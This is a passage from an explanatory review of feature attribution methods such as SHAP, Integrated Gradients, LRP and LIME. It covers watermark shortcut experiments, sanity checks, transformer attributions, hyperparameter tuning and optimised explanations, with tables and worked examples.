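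Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, relabelled photographs of birds by coin flip, so that nothing in the original photograph could predict the label. They then altered only the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network with high accuracy must be using the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered region. This test avoids the dispute over whether attributions should explain the model or the data, because the altered region is the only source of both information about the label and the network's accuracy.

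Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods, but on average it placed only 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Its success also depended heavily on the type of alteration. Methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the same region when it was empty, even though a missing watermark reveals the class just as reliably. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but people need the most help with artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

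### Would the watermark have been highlighted anyway?

One of the best-known successes of attribution methods also involves a watermark. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to an image classifier and noticed that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. Many people took this as proof that LRP can reveal shortcuts. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira et al., 2026) tested whether attribution methods also highlight a watermark that the network has not learned to use as a shortcut.

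They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures have a pale, translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal have the watermark. The third version has no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The results below are AUROCs. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

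| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the networks trained on confounded data falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicates the class, which shows that they learned the shortcut. The networks trained on balanced data show no such fall.

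Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures, once with the watermark and once without. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP that uses gradients), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which passes a modified gradient back through the network. For each picture they calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

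RIW = average attribution of a pixel in the watermark / average attribution of a pixel in the whole image

If attributions reflected which shortcuts a network had learned, the RIW would be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. These are the averages for cat pictures. (Those for watermarked dog pictures are slightly lower but follow the same pattern.)

| Method | No watermark on picture, confounded network | Watermark, confounded network | Watermark, balanced network | Watermark, network that never saw one |
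|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.17 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.01 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.07 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Brightness of the picture itself | 0.97 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

All five methods highlight the watermark whenever it is present, even in networks without the shortcut. Anyone who had looked only at the confounded networks would therefore have missed this and simply repeated the 2019 discovery. The highlighting is strongest in networks that never saw a watermark in training, so a user who compared the maps would suspect the wrong network. Here too, the methods fail to highlight a missing watermark. The confounded networks can treat the empty space as evidence for a cat, but it gets little more than average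 attribution.

Whether the picture has a watermark explains 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW (measured by R²), depending on the method, while whether the network trained on confounded or balanced data explains only 2% to 3%. The second range excludes networks trained without watermarks. Including them raises it to 8% to 31%, mostly because their scores are so high.

The 3% figure slightly understates how much training matters, because half of the test pictures have no watermark, and on those the two kinds of network hardly differ. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that, for watermarked pictures, the choice between confounded and balanced training explains 10% to 20%. That is still too little to be useful. With Integrated Gradients, the two averages over watermarked pictures are about 1.85 and 1.68, and single pictures vary around them by about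 0.23. If the variation is roughly normal, the best possible cut-off would correctly identify the kind of network from one picture only about 64% of the time.

### Brightness and the choice of zero

A defender of these methods could reply that the watermark does affect all three kinds of network. The balanced networks may use it as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. The networks trained without watermarks haven't learned to ignore them, and their AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data. High attributions to the watermark could then describe the model accurately even where there is no shortcut.

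A further experiment by Clark and colleagues makes this defence less plausible. They reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks' accuracy hardly changed. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area gets without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as the Laplace filter does, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to brightness.

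The baseline of zero explains much of this reversal, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9, and the output rises by 0.5 as the pixel goes from black to white. Its attribution is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In the reversed encoding, the same pixel has the value 0.1 and the slope is −0.5, so its attribution is −0.05. The model still gives the same output for every picture, but the baseline has changed from black to white. A pale watermark is close to white, so its attribution shrinks in the same way.

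A second study by Clark and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks to separate 15,000 pictures of animals from 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel described by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Darkening and brightening were equally common and equally informative, so attributions that measured information should have treated them alike. But four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned.

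Deconvolution was the exception, giving lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the confounded networks, as it should. This success is hard to interpret because the same method failed to single out the confounded networks in the watermark study.

The evidence is limited because Clark and colleagues used one type of convolutional network for each study. They controlled the watermark and the lightness but not the animals and vehicles, which may have received even more attribution in some pictures. They also ran every method with its default settings, both for consistency with the 2019 study and because these settings often follow the developers' recommendations. They add that tuning a method against annotated ground truth is usually impossible in real applications.

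A more serious limit is that the study took absolute values of the attributions before averaging, which discarded their signs. A confounded network should treat the watermark as evidence for a dog, while a balanced network has no reason to favour either class. Signed attributions might have shown this difference even where the total amounts were similar. The results therefore show that a bright patch on a heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut, but they don't rule out that the signs are better evidence.

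### Sanity checks with scrambled networks

Earlier work had found evidence that some attributions depend more on the picture than on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the attributions before and after. The second trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its attributions with the original network's. In both cases the attributions should change a lot, because little or nothing of what the original network learned remains.

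The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights the regions that most increase a class's score in the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, which produces clean, attractive maps. These maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

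People could still make out the shape of a bird in Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed attribution, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero almost immediately.

This happens because the method roughly multiplies the input by the gradient. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If a random network has the gradient (0.7, −0.3, 0.5, −0.9), the products are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.9. Another random network with the gradient (−0.2, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4) gives 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.4. The signs are reversed, but a map of absolute values highlights the last two pixels both times. This is also why the absolute values in the watermark study matter.

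Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned what the checks prove, because Adebayo and colleagues used pictures with one central object. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the correct map for a trained network may resemble the map for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object for each network.

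This is the best evidence here that attributions can follow what a network has learned, but it consists mainly of example images, and the networks could ignore the irrelevant object. In the watermark study, the mark overlaps the picture the network has to classify, so even a network that hasn't learned the shortcut cannot ignore it. The studies also tested different methods, and neither of Yona and Greenfeld's multiplies by the input. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the checks but suspect they are so easy to pass that passing doesn't distinguish good methods from bad.

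Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show how easy it can be. One common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, their covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. A method that produced nothing but noise would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so part of their good performance may come from the noise.

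Binder and colleagues also argue that a good method shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights, so the pixel's attribution should stay low. In their example, LRP still gave the surface of a lake low attribution after they randomised the upper layers. This is a fair objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't justify guided backpropagation, whose maps persisted even when every layer was randomised.

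The two kinds of test also rank the methods differently. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. But this is a faithfulness metric, and such metrics give better scores to methods that attribute importance to suppressors, so the result can't establish which methods are best.

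*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation tests and found that all the methods that backpropagate the gradient unmodified are sensitive to the network's weights. Most attributions therefore change when the network changes, but the watermark study shows that this sensitivity may not be enough for a user to tell whether the network has learned a shortcut.

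### Text and transformers

Attributions can also miss the words that matter in text, where there are no bright pixels or edges to mislead a method. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. They trained a network with attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight and combines the words accordingly. It reached 97% accuracy, which is possible only by using the articles. People often read attention weights as attributions, but the articles received just 8.6% of the weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that must first select a few words and then classify the review from those alone nearly always chose the articles. They did less well when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, because they selected some of those too.

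Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many layers of attention, and researchers have adapted LRP to them. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared two such adaptations with leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the output when one word is removed:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every word, so a good approximation from a single pass would save a lot of computation. The test model was BERT, an early and fairly small transformer, trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. The table also includes a faithfulness metric, which measures the difference between the model's outputs when the least important words are removed first and when the most important words are removed first. A larger difference is better.

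| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, single sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, full reviews | Faithfulness, single sentences | Faithfulness, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention weights combined across layers | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
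| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The two forms of LRP differ in how they treat attention weights. CP-LRP holds the weights fixed and passes all the credit to the content of the words. AttnLRP gives half of the credit to the weights and passes it further back through softmax, the function that produced them by turning a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. You et al. found that skipping the softmax step brought the results closer to leave-one-out, especially in the middle and later layers.

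AttnLRP replaces softmax with a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when removing a word changes the weights a lot. Its rule also multiplies the credit by the score itself. Suppose two words both have a score of 1, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the credit that reaches the weights is 0.25 for the first word and 0 for the second, the rule gives the first score 1 × (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.125 and the second −0.125. If both scores were 10, the weights and the output would be the same, but the credit given to each score would be ten times as large.

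A low correlation with leave-one-out doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong. Leave-one-out can miss interchangeable words, such as "wonderful" and "superb", just as changing one feature at a time missed the loan applicant's income and collateral. This may be why both forms of LRP beat leave-one-out by a wide margin on the faithfulness metric for full reviews. You et al. also note that deleting words creates text unlike the training data, and that their results cover only BERT and a very small attention network.

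You et al. also show, without relying on leave-one-out, that AttnLRP can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. This violates a requirement that Sundararajan et al. called implementation invariance. You et al. use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP divides the credit for a product equally between its two factors. If the network first computes 2 × 3 and then multiplies by 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. Leave-one-out gives all three numbers 24 in both cases, because replacing any of them with zero makes the product zero.

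Attention consists largely of multiplications. You et al. trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits and carried out its multiplications in two different orders. The order doesn't affect the network's output, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores.

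## Does tuning a method's settings help?

In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues ran every attribution method with its default settings, so a defender of these methods could argue that better settings would have given better results. Users have many to choose from:

- Integrated Gradients and SHAP need a baseline.
- LIME needs a kernel width, the σ that controls how much distant copies count.
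- The number of samples matters for LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients has a similar setting, the number of steps along its path.
- The noise level in SmoothGrad determines how far its copies stray from the input.
- Image methods can score single pixels or groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
- LRP has several rules for dividing a neuron's share among its inputs, and users can pick a different rule for each layer.

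### Which settings can change a suppressor's score?

The two-feature classifier has weights of 0.70 and −0.71. For the input (0.2, 1.0), most methods gave the suppressor, x₂, a score of −0.71, whereas a method with the SAP would give it zero.

| Method | Setting | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | any number of steps | −0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | any noise level and number of copies | −0.71 |
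| LIME, sampling values around the input | any kernel width, with many samples | −0.71 |
| LIME, sorting values into bins | kernel width | −0.71 × a factor that depends on the width |
| LIME, both features in one group | grouping | −0.57, shared with x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline for x₂ of −1, 0, 1 or 2 | −1.42, −0.71, 0 or +0.71 |
| LRP | γ of 0, 1 or 10 | −0.71, −0.94 or +0.49 |

The settings in the first three rows make no difference because the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that the scores from LIME without bins approach the model's weights as the number of samples grows, at any fixed kernel width. Extra samples therefore only bring the suppressor's score closer to −0.71.

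LIME's usual version for tables sorts each feature's values into bins, which are quartiles by default. Its switches record whether a copy falls in the same bin as the input. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out the scores this version gives for a linear model. Each score is the feature's weight times a factor that depends on the bin and the kernel width, and the factor can be zero.

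For example, take a feature whose value is half a standard deviation above average, so that its bin runs from 0 to 0.67 standard deviations. LIME in effect compares the copies inside the bin with those outside it. With a very wide kernel, the feature is on average 0.43 higher inside the bin, so its score is 0.43 times its weight. At a width of about 0.69 the two averages are equal and the score is zero, whatever the weight. At a width of 0.3 the average is 0.27 lower inside, because most of the nearby copies outside the bin lie above it, and the score has the wrong sign. (This analysis measures closeness using the features' actual values, while LIME's standard program uses the on/off switches.)

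A user could therefore make a suppressor disappear by choosing the right width, but an informative feature with the same value would disappear as well. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) adds that features the model doesn't use get zero attribution, apart from sampling noise. That doesn't help with suppressors, because the model uses them.

Grouping pixels adds their scores together. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, LIME's score for a superpixel resembles the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores. If a group contains an informative pixel and a suppressor, the user sees only their total, here 0.14 − 0.71 = −0.57. Grouping doesn't remove the score when every pixel in the group is a suppressor.

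The LRP row uses a rule with a parameter γ that favours positive weights. A neuron with relevance R gives input j

Rⱼ = R × aⱼ(wⱼ + γwⱼ⁺) / Σ aᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺)

where a is the value of an input, w is its weight, and w⁺ is the same weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. As γ grows, the suppressor's score eventually approaches zero. This looks like a success, but it happens only because the suppressor's weight is negative. If the noise correlation were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the weight would be +0.71, and the suppressor would get +0.71 at every γ. In the earlier dataset where x₂ is informative but has the same weight of −0.71, a large γ would wrongly remove it.

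### Choosing the baseline

The baseline has the most direct effect. Integrated Gradients gives the suppressor x₂ a score of −0.71 × (1.0 − baseline), which is zero only if the baseline for x₂ is 1.0. Any feature scores zero when its baseline equals its value, so this choice doesn't distinguish suppressors from informative features. A fixed baseline of 1.0 would also give x₂ a nonzero score on inputs where it has a different value.

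Using the noise itself as the baseline does work for every input. The noise terms in the example were 1.2 and 1.0, so x₂ gets −0.71 × (1.0 − 1.0) = 0 and x₁ gets 0.70 × (0.2 − 1.2) = −0.70, which correctly points to class −1. But users don't observe the noise. Wilming and colleagues describe work by Kindermans and others that estimates the noise from training data for a relative of LRP. On linear models this reproduces the Pattern approach, so the user has replaced the original method rather than tuned it.

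Changing the baseline doesn't exempt complete and linear methods from the random-guessing theorem either, as long as the new baseline still sometimes falls outside the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this holds even for arbitrarily small ranges.

The theorem doesn't apply when the baseline is inside the range. The loan applicant asked about incomes from $35,000 to $45,000, so suppose the baseline income is $38,000. Income's attribution is then 3 − 2.8 = +0.2 for model A, −0.2 for B and 0 for C, and all three are correct. But each score is just the difference between the model's outputs at $40,000 and $38,000, which the bank could find by running the model at both incomes.

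On simple smooth models, a closer baseline can help a lot. In the quadratic family ax² − x, the attribution at x = 1 had the wrong sign in 31% of models when the baseline was the pair of points ±√0.75. This fell to 15% with a baseline of 0, and to about 1% with a baseline of 0.9, where the score is almost a measure of slope. However, such a score describes only the model's behaviour close to the input.

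### How much do the scores depend on the settings?

Settings can matter more on curved models. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) used LIME to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on wine data. LIME's default kernel width for tables was 0.75, which its program does not explain. Raising the width to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 gave every feature a score of zero. A kernel that narrow puts almost all the weight on copies with every switch on, so LIME has almost nothing to compare them with.

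*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested seven methods on 1,735 photographs. Changing only the random seed changed LIME's map. Another method covers one square patch at a time, and the area it highlighted grew with the size of the patch. These changes did not show in the average accuracy of the explanations over the whole dataset, so a user who tunes a method on average scores may not notice that individual explanations are unstable.

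Smoother maps are not necessarily more accurate. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with a version trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The two networks have clearly different gradients, but as the number of SmoothGrad samples increased, the ordinary network's map became up to 1.4 times as similar to the other network's gradient. Someone who looked only at the smoothed map could miss the difference between the models.

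Smoothing also did not solve the problem of predicting how a network reacts to a change. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients on simple tabular data, but all five did about as well as guessing on images.

### Tuning with the true answer

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen ran the most thorough test of tuning in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They wanted a fair comparison for their own method, PatternLocal, which extends the Pattern approach to non-linear models. For each task and noise level in XAI-TRIS, the benchmark of tetromino shapes, they tried 200 combinations of settings for each method that had settings to tune. They chose the combinations using Bayesian optimisation, which concentrates on settings similar to those that have already done well. Each search took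 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores.

The program searched one set of images for the settings that gave the smallest earth mover's distance between the attributions and the true map of pixels that contain the shape. (This is the distance itself, so lower is better, unlike the score in the five-pixel example.) Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen then compared the methods on a different set of images.

The search covered only some of the settings. It varied the kernel width for LIME, and the number of samples and the noise level for Gradient SHAP. For Integrated Gradients it varied the number of steps and the formula for adding them up, but not the baseline, so a different baseline might have helped. It used the default settings for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and DeepLift, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust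 and LIME had only one, which gave PatternLocal an advantage.

PatternLocal clearly outperformed all the tuned methods on the "exclusive or" and random-position tasks, except when the shapes appeared at random positions on smoothed noise. There, it beat the other attribution methods, but two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, matched or beat it. The shapes' sharp edges helped the filters, as in the earlier tests on XAI-TRIS.

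A smaller experiment with 8 × 8 images shows more directly that suppressors still cause problems. The background changed gradually from white noise to smoothed noise, which turns neighbouring pixels into suppressors, while the strength of the shapes stayed the same. Every method got worse as the share of smoothed noise increased, except PatternLocal, which remained stable. LIME fell further behind as the suppressors became stronger, so tuning the kernel width did not solve the problem.

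In example images, LIME's maps also improved markedly when it represented the image with a low-rank approximation, which builds each picture from a limited number of shared patterns, and got worse when it used superpixels.

### Artificial brain lesions

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen also tested the methods on brain scans with three to five artificial lesions. The network classified the lesions as compact or irregular with more than 90% accuracy. The table gives the earth mover's distance (EMD) and the share of attribution outside the lesions, first for the complete maps and then for only the regions with scores above 0.9. Lower is better in every column.

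| Method | EMD, all | Share outside, all | EMD, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 90% | 0.171 | 57% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 93% | 0.167 | 80% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |
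| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |

On the complete maps, PatternLocal and LIME come last, behind even the edge filters. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen suspect that these two methods have inflated errors because they give many unimportant superpixels low scores. They argue that users look mainly at the most important regions, and above a threshold of 0.9 PatternLocal does have the lowest EMD. But Integrated Gradients places 46% of its remaining attribution inside the lesions, compared with 17% for PatternLocal. The Integrated Gradients figure varies widely between scans, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so a user couldn't rely on any single map.

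The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods is therefore too strong for the lesion data. One reason is that neither LIME nor PatternLocal can precisely outline a lesion that crosses the border between two superpixels, whatever the kernel width.

The tuned methods also did better than most users could expect, because the search used the true answer, which users of a real diagnostic network don't have. Even with this advantage, Integrated Gradients put about nine-tenths of its total attribution outside the lesions. The study compares the tuned methods with one another but not with their default settings, so it doesn't show how much tuning helped each one.

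### Tuning without the true answer

Users who lack the true answer have to optimise a substitute, and their choice of substitute affects the result. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) tested LRP on VGG-13, an image network. They divided its layers into four groups and tried six values of γ, from 0 to 10, in each. They ran every combination with and without canonisation, which takes layers that only rescale their inputs and merges them into neighbouring layers, giving 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations.

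They scored the resulting maps in five ways:

- Faithfulness measures how far the output falls when the program blurs the highest-scoring regions.
- Localisation measures how much attribution lies inside a box around the object.
- Complexity rewards maps that concentrate on few pixels.
- Robustness measures how little the map changes when the image changes slightly.
- Randomisation measures how much the map changes when the user asks about a different class.

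The best configuration differed for each metric, and so did the heatmaps. Robustness depended mainly on γ in the earliest layers, and randomisation mainly on γ in the final ones. According to the faithfulness, localisation and complexity metrics, a high γ in the early layers, which reduces the influence of negative weights, made the maps less noisy.

Canonisation changed the scores even though it doesn't alter the function that a network computes, so LRP violates implementation invariance here, as AttnLRP did. Under one LRP rule, canonisation raised the share of attribution inside the box from 68% to 81% for DenseNet-121, but lowered it from 79% to 73% for EfficientNet-B0. Pahde and colleagues treat canonisation as an option that users can adopt when it improves the metrics.

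Optimising for localisation is risky when the goal is to find shortcuts a network has learned. If the network relies on a watermark in the corner of an image, an accurate map would highlight the corner, which lies outside the box around the object. The metric would count this as an error, so optimising for it could select the settings that best hide the shortcut.

Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025), in *o-MEGA*, automated the choice of both method and settings for models that match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Five people marked the words that explained why a post matched a claim, which left 512 usable pairs after the researchers removed those without a majority. The program scored eleven methods on faithfulness and on plausibility, which is agreement with the marked words. These are five of the results:

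| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (covers a few words at a time) | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
| Gradient | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion, but that recommendation depends almost entirely on plausibility. Faithfulness ranges only from 0.927 to 0.967 across all eleven methods, while plausibility ranges from 0.354 to 0.675. Gradient SHAP would overtake occlusion only if faithfulness counted for more than 92% of the total.

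The winner also depended on the search procedure. Three searches that combined the two scores into one all selected the gradient. Of four searches that kept the scores separate, two selected occlusion and two the gradient. The settings also covered a narrow range, such as 80 or 90 samples for LIME.

Plausibility has the same weakness as localisation. If the model matched a post to a claim because of an irrelevant word, an accurate attribution would highlight that word and differ from the annotations. The search would then score a method higher if it highlighted what people expected to see. Kriš and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness and plausibility often conflict and let users choose how much weight to give each.

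Tuning still helps when the problem is a poor estimate. Users can take more samples until different random seeds give nearly the same scores, which they can check without knowing the true scores. They can also choose a baseline that matches their question, or an LRP rule that produces less noisy maps. But a suppressor can still get credit when scores are more precise or stable, because the usual settings contain no information about which features are associated with the target.

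## Does optimising the explanation itself help?

Tuning only searches among the scores that a given method can produce. A more ambitious approach treats the scores themselves as unknowns. The user chooses a loss, a formula whose value grows as an explanation gets worse, and a program looks for the scores e that make it smallest:

e* = the e that minimises L(e; f, x)

The loss usually depends only on the model f and the input x, so computing it doesn't require knowing the true answer. It can measure any property a user wants in an explanation.

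### Searching for the best ranking

If a faithfulness metric measures how good an explanation is, we could simply search for the explanation with the best value. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for two popular metrics of text explanations. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let l run from 0 to the number of words:

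comprehensiveness = average over l of [ f(x) − f(x without its l top-ranked words) ]

sufficiency = average over l of [ f(x) − f(only the l top-ranked words) ]

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Suppose a model gives "a wonderful film" a 90% chance of being positive, and this falls to 50% whenever "wonderful" is missing. If the explanation ranks "wonderful" first, removing the top zero, one, two and three words lowers the probability by 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so comprehensiveness, the average drop, is 0.3. If it ranks "wonderful" last, the probability drops only when all three words are removed, and comprehensiveness is 0.1.

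Both metrics depend only on the order of the words, but a 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ possible orders, so Zhou and Shah used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time. The program tries every word in first place, then every remaining word in second place, and so on, keeping up to 100 of the best partial rankings each time. It can score an unfinished ranking because both metrics are sums over the steps.

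They tested the search on a language model that classifies film reviews. The first three columns below are faithfulness metrics, and the search optimised the first two. The last two columns come from ground-truth benchmarks. To build these, they gave the reviews random labels and planted words that revealed the label. In one, they added a sentence such as "I like this movie" to the reviews of one class. In the other, they replaced common words, for example using "a" in one class and "the" in the other. Precision is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words.

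| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Words removed before the decision flips | Precision, added sentence | Precision, replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 41% | 0.79 | 0.40 |
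| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 55% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72% | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Beam search clearly outperformed the other methods on the metrics it optimised and took slightly less time than LIME. It also needed to remove the fewest words to flip the decision, a metric it did not optimise directly. The usual worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. For example, the search might have exploited the model's odd reactions to particular half-deleted sentences. To check, Zhou and Shah added noise to the rankings, which swapped the positions of many words. The optimised rankings lost quality slightly faster than others on some metrics but usually stayed ahead.

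The benchmark results are less impressive. The search did best where deleting the planted sentence turns a review back into one from the other class, which is the kind of change that comprehensiveness measures. Where the classes differed by "the" and "a", deleting one word does not produce the other, and both LIME and SHAP did better than the search. When both classes had their own added sentences, LIME, occlusion and even the plain gradient beat it. An optimised explanation is therefore most accurate when the metric measures the kind of change that separates the classes.

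A high score on a metric is also weak evidence of correctness because almost any method is optimal on some metric. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion, which removes one word at a time, is optimal on two of the metrics they study. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show that LIME, the gradient and SHAP each minimise the same kind of fitting error but use different altered inputs. The choice of altered inputs for the test therefore largely determines which method scores best. Benchmarks with planted words avoid this problem because the explanation method has no access to the answer.

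### Averaging several methods

A less radical approach keeps the existing methods but optimises how to combine them. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) compute a weighted average of several attributions for each prediction:

e = ω₁e¹ + … + ωₖeᵏ, where the weights ω are not negative and add up to 1

They choose the weights to minimise average sensitivity, infidelity or the sum of both. Average sensitivity measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of random changes I to the input:

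infidelity = average of ( I · e − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

With squared errors like these, finding the weights is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve exactly. Decker and colleagues prove that

loss of the average = average of the losses − average squared distance of the methods from their average

where all the averages use the weights ω. (For infidelity, the distance is between the methods' predictions of the effects.)

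For example, suppose the best score for a feature, according to the metric, is 1.0, and two methods give it 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. With equal weights the combined score is 0.9, which is 0.3 away from each method's score, so its squared error is 0.10 − 0.3² = 0.01. Weights of ⅓ and ⅔ give exactly 1.0. The gain comes from the disagreement between the methods, so there is no gain if they all return the same scores.

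On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the optimised averages clearly improved the metrics. For the network ResNet18, infidelity fell to 2.60, compared with 2.92 for the best single method and 2.93 for a plain average. The program used only 50 random changes to find the weights, and the gains held on 200 new ones. But optimising one property could worsen another. The average with the best robustness had an infidelity of 2.96, slightly worse than the best single method's.

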